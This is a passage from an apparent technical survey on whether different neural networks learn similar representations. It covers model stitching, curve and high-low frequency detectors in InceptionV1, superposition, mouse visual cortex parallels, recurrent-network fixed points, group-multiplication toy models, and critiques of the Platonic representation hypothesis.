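The middle layers probably provide the best evidence of a deeper resemblance. Near the input, stitching works even with untrained networks, and near the output, the stitching layer may only need to pass on the class. In between, the receiver still has substantial computation to do. For example, Bansal and colleagues trained one source network only to separate animals from objects, yet the first half of its layers could replace those of a ten-class network. A researcher can check whether the receiver's upper layers contribute by training a linear classifier directly on the source layer. If that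 classifier matches the stitched network's accuracy, the upper layers may be adding nothing.

A failed stitch is also useful evidence, and Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing a lack of similarity. But Csiszárik and colleagues point out that a stitched network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what stitching could achieve, because training can miss a better stitching layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models with different data and objectives, including some trained on text as well as images, can be stitched reliably if the stitching layer is trained appropriately.

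## Inspecting features one by one: Olah et al. and the universality claim

Neuron matching, similarity indexes and stitching can show that two networks have similar representations without identifying the features they share. Olah and colleagues first spent what they describe as thousands of hours trying to establish what individual neurons respond to, mostly in InceptionV1, and then looked for the same kinds of neuron in other networks.

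They make three claims in *Zoom In*:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

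Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative, and modelled them on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues think stating a strong claim is useful even if it may turn out to be false. They add that research on circuits could continue without universality, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and could not hope for a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to all models.

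Their glossary definition of a universal feature is stricter than the third claim, because it requires the feature to form "reliably". A feature that appeared in two of fifty networks would have formed across models, but not reliably.

### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Olah and colleagues consider the high correlations in earlier studies, such as that of Li and colleagues, suggestive but not definitive evidence of universality. For example, a neuron that detects fur texture and another that detects dog bodies could be highly correlated even though they detect different features.

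A small calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose 10 per cent of image crops show a dog's body, always covered in fur, and another 2 per cent show fur on some other animal. If each detector outputs 1 when its property is present and 0 otherwise, then

correlation = (0.10 − 0.10 × 0.12) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 0.90

Yet the detectors respond differently to every furry animal that isn't a dog. If other furry animals were as common as dogs, the correlation would fall to 0.67. As with the ski and snow detectors, the correlation depends on the choice of pictures, and in both cases the pair would meet Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 for a match.

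Olah and colleagues write that better evidence would come from characterising several features in detail and showing that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, researchers would find analogous features in several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

Incoming weights could distinguish a dog-head detector from a fur-texture detector even if both fire on nearly the same pictures. InceptionV1 assembles a dog's head from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and a fur-texture detector shouldn't need the eyes or snout. The researchers can compare these weights meaningfully because they have already identified the neurons at both ends of each one.

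### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

Olah and colleagues' main example of a well-characterised feature comes from mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. A family of ten neurons there responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. Curves are a useful test case because they fall between edges, which researchers broadly agree that networks detect, and things like ears, which many doubt that they detect.

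The seven arguments are meant as a general toolkit for other features too:

1. **Feature visualisation.** Starting from random noise, the researchers adjust an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is reliably a curve. Everything the procedure adds is there because it raised the activation, so this shows that curves cause the neuron to fire and don't just accompany something else that does.
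2. **Dataset examples.** The ImageNet pictures that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated curves.
3. **Synthetic examples.** The neuron responds to drawn curves near its preferred orientation, across a range of curvatures and backgrounds. It doesn't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
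4. **Joint tuning.** When the researchers rotate a picture that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually stops firing and the one for the next orientation starts.
5. **Implementation.** The weights from earlier layers form a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. **Use.** The neurons in later layers that rely on the curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
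7. **A handwritten copy.** The researchers can set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the method, and get similar behaviour.

The arguments make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, dataset examples alone might suggest that neuron 379 in this layer detects clocks, because many of the photographs that excite it most show them. But some of the drawn curves, with no clock in them, excite the neuron far more than typical photographs do, which counts against that interpretation.

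Weak activations are harder to explain. Neuron 379 fires in only about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. Strong activations nearly always went with curves. But when cases are weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves account for only 55 per cent of the total.

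Olah and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors. They traced which neurons in the previous layer had excited neuron 379, and found that many images labelled as unrelated contained faint curves. This explanation is plausible, but they trusted the neuron over the human label in disputed cases, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They say only that any other cause of firing must be rare or weak. The neurons are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift their activations by several standard deviations.

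### Reading the curve circuit from the weights

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each curve detector to each neuron it draws on in the layer below. The sum that the curve detector passes to its ReLU at position x in the image is

b + Σ_c Σ_p W(c, p) · a_c(x + p)

Here c runs over the neurons of the lower layer and p over the 25 positions in the grid; a_c is the activation of neuron c, and b is the bias. The real connection has two steps, and Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which leaves out one ReLU.

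Some of the earlier neurons are simpler curve detectors. If one of them responds most to an orientation similar to the later neuron's, the positive weights connecting the two form an arc in the shape of the larger curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve that lie along this arc and point the right way. If the earlier neuron responds most to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

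Suppose the arc covers five positions, with weights of 1 for matching pieces and −1 for opposite ones. A complete matching curve adds up to 5. Five opposite pieces add up to −5, which ReLU turns into 0. The negative weights also keep the neuron from firing at a cluttered texture that excites both kinds of lower neuron equally, because the sum is then 0. These numbers are invented, but the real weights follow this pattern, rotated for each member of the family.

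Olah and colleagues note that the role of many smaller weights is also unclear to them. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by hand to test how much of the behaviour the main pattern explains. These detectors responded to drawn curves, over a range of radii and orientations, roughly as InceptionV1's own neurons do. The method they had inferred from the weights is therefore enough to detect drawn curves, but the test doesn't show whether the smaller weights matter for photographs.

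### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors are harder to guess in advance than curve detectors, which neuroscientists had already found in animals. They respond when one side of their field of view contains a fine pattern (high spatial frequency) and the other a coarse or blurred one (low spatial frequency). A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background.

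Schubert and colleagues (2021) found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, and described them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. They drew patterns with different frequencies on the two sides, then varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio of the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle. Besides the edges of objects, the neurons also respond to the text of a watermark and to the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen.

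There are at least two ways to build such a neuron. It could combine lower neurons that already have an orientation, or it could place unoriented detectors of fine and coarse patterns on opposite sides of a line. To find out which, Schubert and colleagues approximated the incoming weights of the detectors by two terms:

W(c, p, d) ≈ h(c) · H(p, d) + l(c) · L(p, d)

The index c stands for a lower neuron, p for a position and d for a detector. The nonnegative values h(c) and l(c) measure how much neuron c belongs to each of two groups. H and L describe where each group excites or inhibits a detector, so they can have either sign.

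One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. H and L were close to mirror images, so one group excites a detector where the other inhibits it. This supports the second way of building the neurons, in which the orientation comes from how the parts are arranged. Schubert and colleagues also found that eight of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to these detectors help to detect boundaries. Many of these later neurons respond the same way whichever side has the finer pattern.

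### What the comparison between networks covers

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show examples of both families in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also mention seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet, and in models trained on the scene photographs of Places365. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. They suspected that universality was true, but couldn't say whether low-level visual features were typical or an exception.

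Schubert and colleagues found individual high-low frequency neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. For an AlexNet trained on Places, they report only candidate neurons, in three orientations. They also split the weights into two groups in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and each time found one group for high frequencies and one for low, again with nearly symmetrical weights.

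This is the closest the Circuits articles described here come to showing the same weights between analogous features. A narrow step between the two layers in InceptionV1 could make the groups look cleaner than they are, but similar groups also appeared in networks without it. The evidence is still weaker than it could be, because the method always returns two groups. The result therefore depends on what those groups respond to, which Schubert and colleagues judged for the other networks by looking at visualisations. They don't report a score for how similar the weights are or compare them with the weights of unrelated features.

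The choice of examples is a bigger limitation. Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, but they don't say how many models that was or estimate what share of a layer's neurons belongs to families that recur. Two striking families are enough to show that some features recur, but the average neuron could still be unique to its network.

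Both families also belong to early layers. The fur-and-dog objection applies mainly to later layers, where *Zoom In* does not compare networks. It does describe a circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1, in which separate pathways for heads facing left and right inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons respond to both. But ImageNet requires a network to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. A network trained to recognise scenes would benefit much less from this circuit, so its absence there would not be surprising. Even the Places models were trained to classify photographs, so their task differs only modestly from ImageNet classification.

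Human judgement affects the comparison too. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b looked like an upward curve detector with puzzling extra responses. The researchers then saw from dataset examples that it responds to the rims of cups and pans viewed at an angle. Whether a plain curve detector in another network counts as its analogue depends on the description one chooses.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues' automated search for matching neurons in 2026 is far more systematic than browsing a network for interesting ones. But it also relies on correlation, so it can still match a neuron that detects fur with one that detects dogs.

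### Cats, cars and superposition

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues consider such polysemantic neurons a major challenge for inspecting features one by one, because the weights between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

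Olah and colleagues found a clue to why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In mixed4c, a later layer, one neuron detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car detector, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This can't be because the network failed to tell cars and dogs apart, since it had already separated cars from everything else. They call this arrangement superposition and suggest that it saves neurons for more important features.

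Mixing features in this way works as long as they rarely occur together. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for a different dog feature, and a car makes all three output 0.5. A later neuron that adds the three values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU will output 0.5 for a car and 0 for any single dog feature. But if two dog features appear at once, it outputs 1 and wrongly signals a car. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions but a vast number of nearly perpendicular ones, so a large network can store many features with little interference.

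If one network spread its car feature across dog neurons and another across boat neurons, both would have the feature, but no single neuron would match between them, and their weights would be hard to compare too. Inspecting neurons one by one therefore works best where each neuron carries a single feature, as the curve detectors seem to. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day "unfold" a network into pure features, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders now attempt.

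### From artificial networks to the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues also wrote that finding a feature in brains after first seeing it in artificial networks would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Curve detectors don't qualify, because neuroscientists already knew about them. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found neurons that resemble them. The primary visual cortex is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The study used the following procedure:

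1. Show 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Train a convolutional network to predict how each neuron responds to any image. On new images, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the recordings, after a correction for noise, across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.
3. Use this model to generate the image that excites each neuron most. Then generate 20 further images that differ from one another as much as possible but still produce at least 85 per cent of that response in the model.
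4. Show the generated images to the same mice and record the same neurons again.

The 20 images show how an input can vary and still activate a neuron. For many neurons, one part of the field of view had to contain a fixed pattern. The other had to contain a particular texture, but any piece of that texture could appear there.

The recordings support this. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the single most exciting image. Images the researchers built to follow the two-part scheme produced 86 per cent of the response to the varied images, while those with texture across the whole field of view produced only 31 per cent.

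The link to high-low frequency detectors is that about 77 per cent of 1,200 randomly selected neurons preferred higher frequencies in the textured part than in the fixed part. To test whether this preference helps to detect boundaries, Ding, Tran and colleagues took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. In some images the stripes were the same throughout, and in others they differed between bird and background in frequency, orientation or both. For 99.1 per cent of the neurons, the image that excited them most contained a boundary, and for 77.5 per cent the two sides differed in frequency.

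Those percentages partly reflect the choice of images, since three of the four types had a boundary and two had a difference in frequency. Simulated versions of the classical cells that neuroscientists have described since the 1960s are a better comparison. When shown the same four types of image, 75 to 83 per cent of these preferred uniform stripes. The researchers ran the stripe test only in the model, not in living mice.

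The model is itself a convolutional network, so it could be biased towards patterns that such networks respond to strongly. The recordings are evidence that this bias does not explain the two-part structure, as are control experiments in which a different model design and a different method of generating images gave similar results. The preference for frequency boundaries has less direct support.

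Ding, Tran and colleagues write that the structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be a common feature of biological and artificial vision. They had made a stronger claim in the abstract of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits that sentence.

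The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The method wasn't designed to find frequency boundaries, so their appearance is evidence for universality. But the comparison relies on descriptions of the two kinds of neuron, and the researchers don't report testing both on the same images. The match is also inexact, because in the mouse one side tolerates shifts and the other doesn't, a difference that Schubert and colleagues don't describe in their detectors.

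There is also no evidence yet that the same circuit produces both. Ding, Tran and colleagues had wiring data for 706 connected pairs of neurons in one mouse. On their index of how much variation a neuron tolerates, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher than the sending one, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This comparison is relevant to how tolerance builds up from neuron to neuron, but it doesn't show whether separate detectors of high and low frequencies feed the two parts. The researchers expect more complete wiring data to allow closer tests of how the inputs shape this structure.

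The finding may not extend to primates, and Ding, Tran and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that the orientation a mouse neuron prefers can vary across its field of view, unlike in the Gabor-like neurons of primates. So even Gabor filters, the most widely accepted example of a universal feature in artificial networks, describe the primary visual cortex less well in mice than in primates.

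## Tests of universality across many networks

Universality is a claim about networks in general, so testing it requires many networks. Some researchers train many small networks on tasks simple enough that they can work out how each network solves them. Others measure how much existing large models have in common.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. A recurrent network reads its input one time step at a time and carries its activations over to the next step:

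h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here h_t is the network's state (its activations at step t), x_t is the input, and F is the function that the weights define. The researchers combined four architectures, two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of the penalty on large weights into 96 configurations, and trained each from 30 seeds. One architecture was the plain or "vanilla" design, and the other three were gated, meaning they had extra parts that control how much of the old state to keep.

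The researchers wanted to compare how the networks computed, so they looked for fixed points. A fixed point is a state that doesn't change from one step to the next while the input stays constant. Suppose a network has one neuron and must remember whether its last nonzero input was +1 or −1, and it follows the rule

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + 3x_t)

While the input is 0, this network has fixed points at 0.96, −0.96 and 0. Near 0.96, each step shrinks a small disturbance to about a sixth of its size, so the state returns and the memory lasts. Near 0, each step doubles the disturbance, so the state moves away. If the state is −0.96 and an input of +1 arrives, the state jumps to 0.80 and then settles at 0.96.

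In a network with many neurons, the behaviour near a fixed point h* is approximately

h_t ≈ h* + J(h_{t−1} − h*)

The matrix J describes how each activation depends on the activations one step earlier. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which small disturbances grow or shrink along particular directions. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the fixed point is stable.

| Task | What recurred across networks | What varied |
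|---|---|---|
| Remember the last nonzero value (+1 or −1) of each of three inputs | Eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, with unstable points between them | Geometry of the activations |
| Produce a sine wave at the frequency the input specifies | One fixed point per frequency, which the state circles at roughly the right speed | Geometry, and small errors in that speed |
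| Add up one of two noisy inputs, as a cue directs | A row of fixed points, approximately a line, that stores the running total | Geometry, how many directions store the total, and some of the layout |

For the memory task, the researchers turned each layout of fixed points into a graph. They started the network's state near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went. The resulting graphs were very similar across architectures and nonlinear functions.

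SVCCA scores, by contrast, grouped the networks by architecture and nonlinear function in all three tasks, and CKA produced similar groups. Some difference in geometry is unavoidable. For example, a plain ReLU network still needs two stable states to store its two memories, but it can't place them at 0.96 and −0.96 because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. But shifting or stretching a representation doesn't change its SVCCA scores, so the differences they showed must involve more than a shift or stretch.

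In the third task, the networks carried out the same strategy in different ways. An eigenvalue of 1 preserves a disturbance exactly, as a running total requires. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, an input of 1 would shrink to 0.04 by the end of the task's 30 steps. Vanilla networks stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues close to 1. Even the layout of the fixed points was not fully universal, since it differed somewhat between networks with different nonlinear functions.

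On this task, SVCCA could score a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different nonlinear function. In such cases, the score depends more on the design of the neurons than on what the networks have learned.

The agreement on fixed points is strong evidence that networks can share a computation without sharing a geometry, but it is less surprising than it first appears. The comparison requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the networks with an unusual number (fewer than 10 per cent of the total), which were the most likely to have found a different solution. The tasks also leave little room for alternatives. A network that must hold any of eight combinations for many steps needs eight lasting states, and stable fixed points are an obvious way to get them.

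### One algorithm with interchangeable parts

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) chose tasks that can have several equally correct solutions. Their networks learned to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set, and every operation has an inverse. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called S5. Given two reorderings a and b, the network has to output ab, the single reordering equivalent to applying both.

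The algorithm they found turns this problem into matrix multiplication. One can assign every element a of a group a matrix ρ(a) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, which is a different use of the word from a layer's activations, so "matrix family" is a safer name here. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
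3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which equals tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)). Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

The score is highest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ is then the operation that changes nothing. For some matrix families, other answers can tie with the correct one.

On a clock with five hours, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. One family of matrices represents the hours as rotations, with a fifth of a turn per hour, and the score for answer c is then 2cos(72° × (7 − c)). A second family rotates by two fifths of a turn per hour.

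| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a fifth of a turn per hour | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Score with two fifths of a turn per hour | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both scores | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

A network can always answer correctly using either family alone, but using both separates the correct answer from the others more clearly. Suppose one network's hidden layer contains only the sine and cosine of the first rotation for a + b, and another's contains only those of the second. The two networks give the same answers by the same method, but over all pairs of hours, every correlation between their hidden layers is zero, and so is their linear CKA.

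Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail one network trained on S5, which used two matrix families. The "sign" family only records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" family consists of 4 by 4 matrices. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 worked with the standard family, 7 worked with the sign family and 2 never fired. The scores predicted from the two families explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the standard family's product ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that the algorithm doesn't use didn't hurt performance and often improved it.

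The evidence for the multiplication step is the least direct part of this account. ReLU neurons don't multiply, so the network has to approximate multiplication, and only about 11 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons came from ρ(ab). Most of the rest came from the separate inputs ρ(a) and ρ(b). The removal experiments are good evidence that the network needs the ρ(ab) part, but weaker evidence of how the network computes it.

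### Strong and weak universality

The researchers then trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each. All the networks appeared to use this algorithm, but they did not all use the same matrix families. Over 50 seeds on S5, the sign and standard families were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the family of 6 by 6 matrices never appeared. The number of families also varied, with transformers consistently learning fewer than the simpler networks despite having more parameters.

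To describe this result, Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality:

- Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways.
- Weak universality means that the models follow common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Their results support the weak form and contradict the strong form, even though the networks in the 50-seed experiment shared their architecture and task. Which families the networks learned was not completely random. They consistently learned the simple sign family first, and smaller matrices were generally more common. But of two families of 4 by 4 matrices with comparable complexity, the networks more often learned the one that performs slightly worse for a given size of weights.

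The principle these networks share is specific enough to make weak universality an informative claim, whereas a sufficiently vague principle would cover every network. A network could have memorised the 14,400 products of S5 one by one, and these networks did begin by memorising their training examples before switching to the general method. Finding the same method in every group and both architectures is therefore a meaningful result, at least for very small networks on purely mathematical tasks.

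Whether universality counts as strong also depends on the level of description. Nearly all the recurrent networks trained on the memory task learned the same layout of fixed points, but their activations had different geometries. Under weak universality, researchers could still compile the "periodic table" of possible features that Olah and colleagues hoped for, but studying one network would not tell them which of those features another network uses.

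### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Nobody can yet fully work out how a large model solves its task, so researchers have to compare large models using similarity measures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim to come from such comparisons. It proposes that networks with different objectives, training data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and text are like the shadows, and models supposedly recover more and more of the world that produces both.

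They measured alignment by comparing nearest neighbours. For each input i, one finds the k inputs with the most similar activations in model A and does the same in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

alignment = average over i of |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. The two models count as aligned if, for instance, the vision model places a picture of a castle near the same other items as the language model places its caption. If the comparison uses each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), two unrelated models would share about 10/1,023 of them, or 0.01.

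They chose this measure partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also compares how models relate very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact degree of similarity may not matter.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks. The models that did well on more tasks were more aligned with one another. In a second comparison, language models that predicted text better were more aligned with vision models, although the language models had not been trained on images. The alignment score reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but means that the models disagreed on more than eight of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

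The vision survey has a confounder, because its strong models probably had more in common in architecture and training data than its weak ones. Of the 78 models, 60 were ResNets trained by contrastive learning, many of them on synthetic images, and another 17 were transformers trained with methods such as CLIP and DINO. The transformers probably made up most of the strong group.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical example of what models could be converging on. Certain contrastive learners, which train by telling things that occur together from things that don't, end up with dot products that match the pointwise mutual information of two events, up to a constant:

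PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

Suppose two events each occur in 10 per cent of time windows and occur together in 4 per cent. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the two pictures occur together as often as the two events do, and so do the two captions. A vision model and a language model would then both learn the value 1.39.

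Real captions leave out details. If they call both a robin and a crow "a bird", the language model can't learn how often each appears near snow. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the information two inputs share caps alignment. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions raised alignment.

### Re-analyses with more data and better baselines

Alignment scores can rise with model size even without convergence. Wider layers inflate CKA when there are few inputs. Depth also inflates scores because Huh and colleagues compared many pairs of layers and reported the best match. If unrelated layers exceed some score 1 per cent of the time, the best of 144 independent pairs exceeds it 76 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances to get a high score.

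*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both problems by repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers on shuffled captions. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between measured similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. These results still support a weaker claim, which the paper calls the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours.

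*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) challenged the neighbour result by repeating the test with a million image-caption pairs instead of 1,024. The tendency of better language models to align better with vision became much weaker. This may be partly because the test becomes harder with more inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that if the number of neighbours, k, stays fixed, adding inputs shrinks each neighbourhood, and argues that the drop in scores is at least partly an effect of scale.

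Ten neighbours are about the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs, but only the closest 0.001 per cent of a million. In the small set, a dog's neighbours might be various animals, and models can agree on those if they both represent animals. In the large set, the neighbours might be ten almost identical dogs, and the caption may lack the detail needed to pick out the same ones. Keeping the neighbourhood at 1 per cent would require about 10,000 neighbours. The two results are compatible if language and vision models share broad categories but not fine distinctions. If so, "convergence" is too strong a word for the original result.

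The trend also depends on the choice of measure. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by overlap between nearest neighbours, and researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but finds the Platonic explanation unclear. It argues that representations can't converge to the probability distribution over events in the world, because that distribution is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that models converge on a representation of that distribution. Their PMI example is one candidate, but it covers only an idealised world.

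A philosophical objection applies to all these measures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance can't solve the "disjunction problem". If an internal state occurs both for dogs and for fur, it could represent dogs, fur, or "dogs or fur", and correlations alone don't show which. Olah and colleagues had made much the same point about single neurons.

### Which dimensions recur in 162 vision models

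A single alignment score doesn't show what the models have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, split the representations of 162 vision models into parts and measured how often each part recurs. The set included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, with a range of training objectives and datasets. The method works as follows:

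1. Show each model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and record the activations in the layer before the output.
2. Compute the similarity of every two photographs with the RBF kernel, which gives one table S per model.
3. Find a table W with 50 columns and no negative entries such that WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension and gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might have high weights for animals, for example.
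4. For every two models, pair their dimensions one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. Give each dimension a universality score, which is its average similarity to its partners in the other 161 models:

universality(w) = average over other models of cos²(w, partner of w)

The researchers corrected the scores for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than shuffled photographs would produce. Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model had a median agreement of only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64 per cent of what was realistically possible. Most models had both highly universal and highly specific dimensions. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored near the bottom. The ranking of models stayed largely the same when the researchers used a different set of photographs or left out whole families of models.

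The universal dimensions were much easier for people to understand. Online participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no interpretation for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, alone or together with appearance. The least universal dimensions that participants could interpret were more often about colour or texture.

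The study mainly examined the layer before the output, where networks have already combined edges into objects, so its result is compatible with the finding that edge detectors are among the most universal features. At three earlier depths, universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, but fewer of them concerned meaning.

Architecture, training objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which models had more universal dimensions. The performance result is in tension with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that better models have more in common. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues measured alignment between whole layers in a different set of models.

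Mahner and colleagues also compared the models with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques and with people's judgements of which objects are similar. Models with more universal dimensions predicted both the recordings and the judgements better. The macaque result is useful evidence because the dimensions were chosen without data from animals. It doesn't show that the brain contains the same features, since a dimension can help predict a response without matching any one neuron.

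However, the model-specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's table of similarities as the universal ones did (the correlation between universality and contribution was 0.01). An average score also doesn't show how a dimension recurs. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the models have an exact copy or that all of them have a partial match. One-to-one pairing also lowers the score when models divide things up more or less finely. If one model has a dimension for animals and another has separate, equally large dimensions for mammals and birds, the best match scores only 0.5, even though both models distinguish the same animals from everything else. Li and colleagues' neuron matching had the same problem.

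### Are robust networks more alike?

Networks may agree more closely than ordinary ones do if they are trained to be robust, that is, to resist small input changes calculated to cause mistakes. Jones and colleagues argued in 2022 that robust networks have similar representations for a given task whatever their architecture or seed. They based this partly on CKA scores, and used only ImageNet.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the test with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, more robust networks were more similar to each other by all four measures, which supports the original claim. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the measure based on nearest neighbours showed a significant relation between robustness and similarity.

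On ordinary images, robust networks gave the same answers as one another less often than standard networks did, which is evidence against universal behaviour. Robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and networks that make more mistakes have more opportunity to disagree, but less accurate networks could still make the same mistakes.

The result changed when they used images that isolate what a network relies on. They made each image by altering a picture of one class to match the network's activations for a target picture of another class. Athanasiadis and colleagues used a similar method for stitching but started from random noise. With these images, more robust networks gave more similar answers and had more similar representations, on both large and small datasets. This agrees with the stitching results for robust networks.

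Klabunde and colleagues traced the differing answers to the final classification layer. Retraining that layer made the networks' answers more alike. Robust training therefore seems to make networks rely on more similar properties of the image, without making them use those properties in the same way. The researchers call this partial universality.

### Why networks might agree

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain. Common representations have at least three possible explanations, which can all be partly true.

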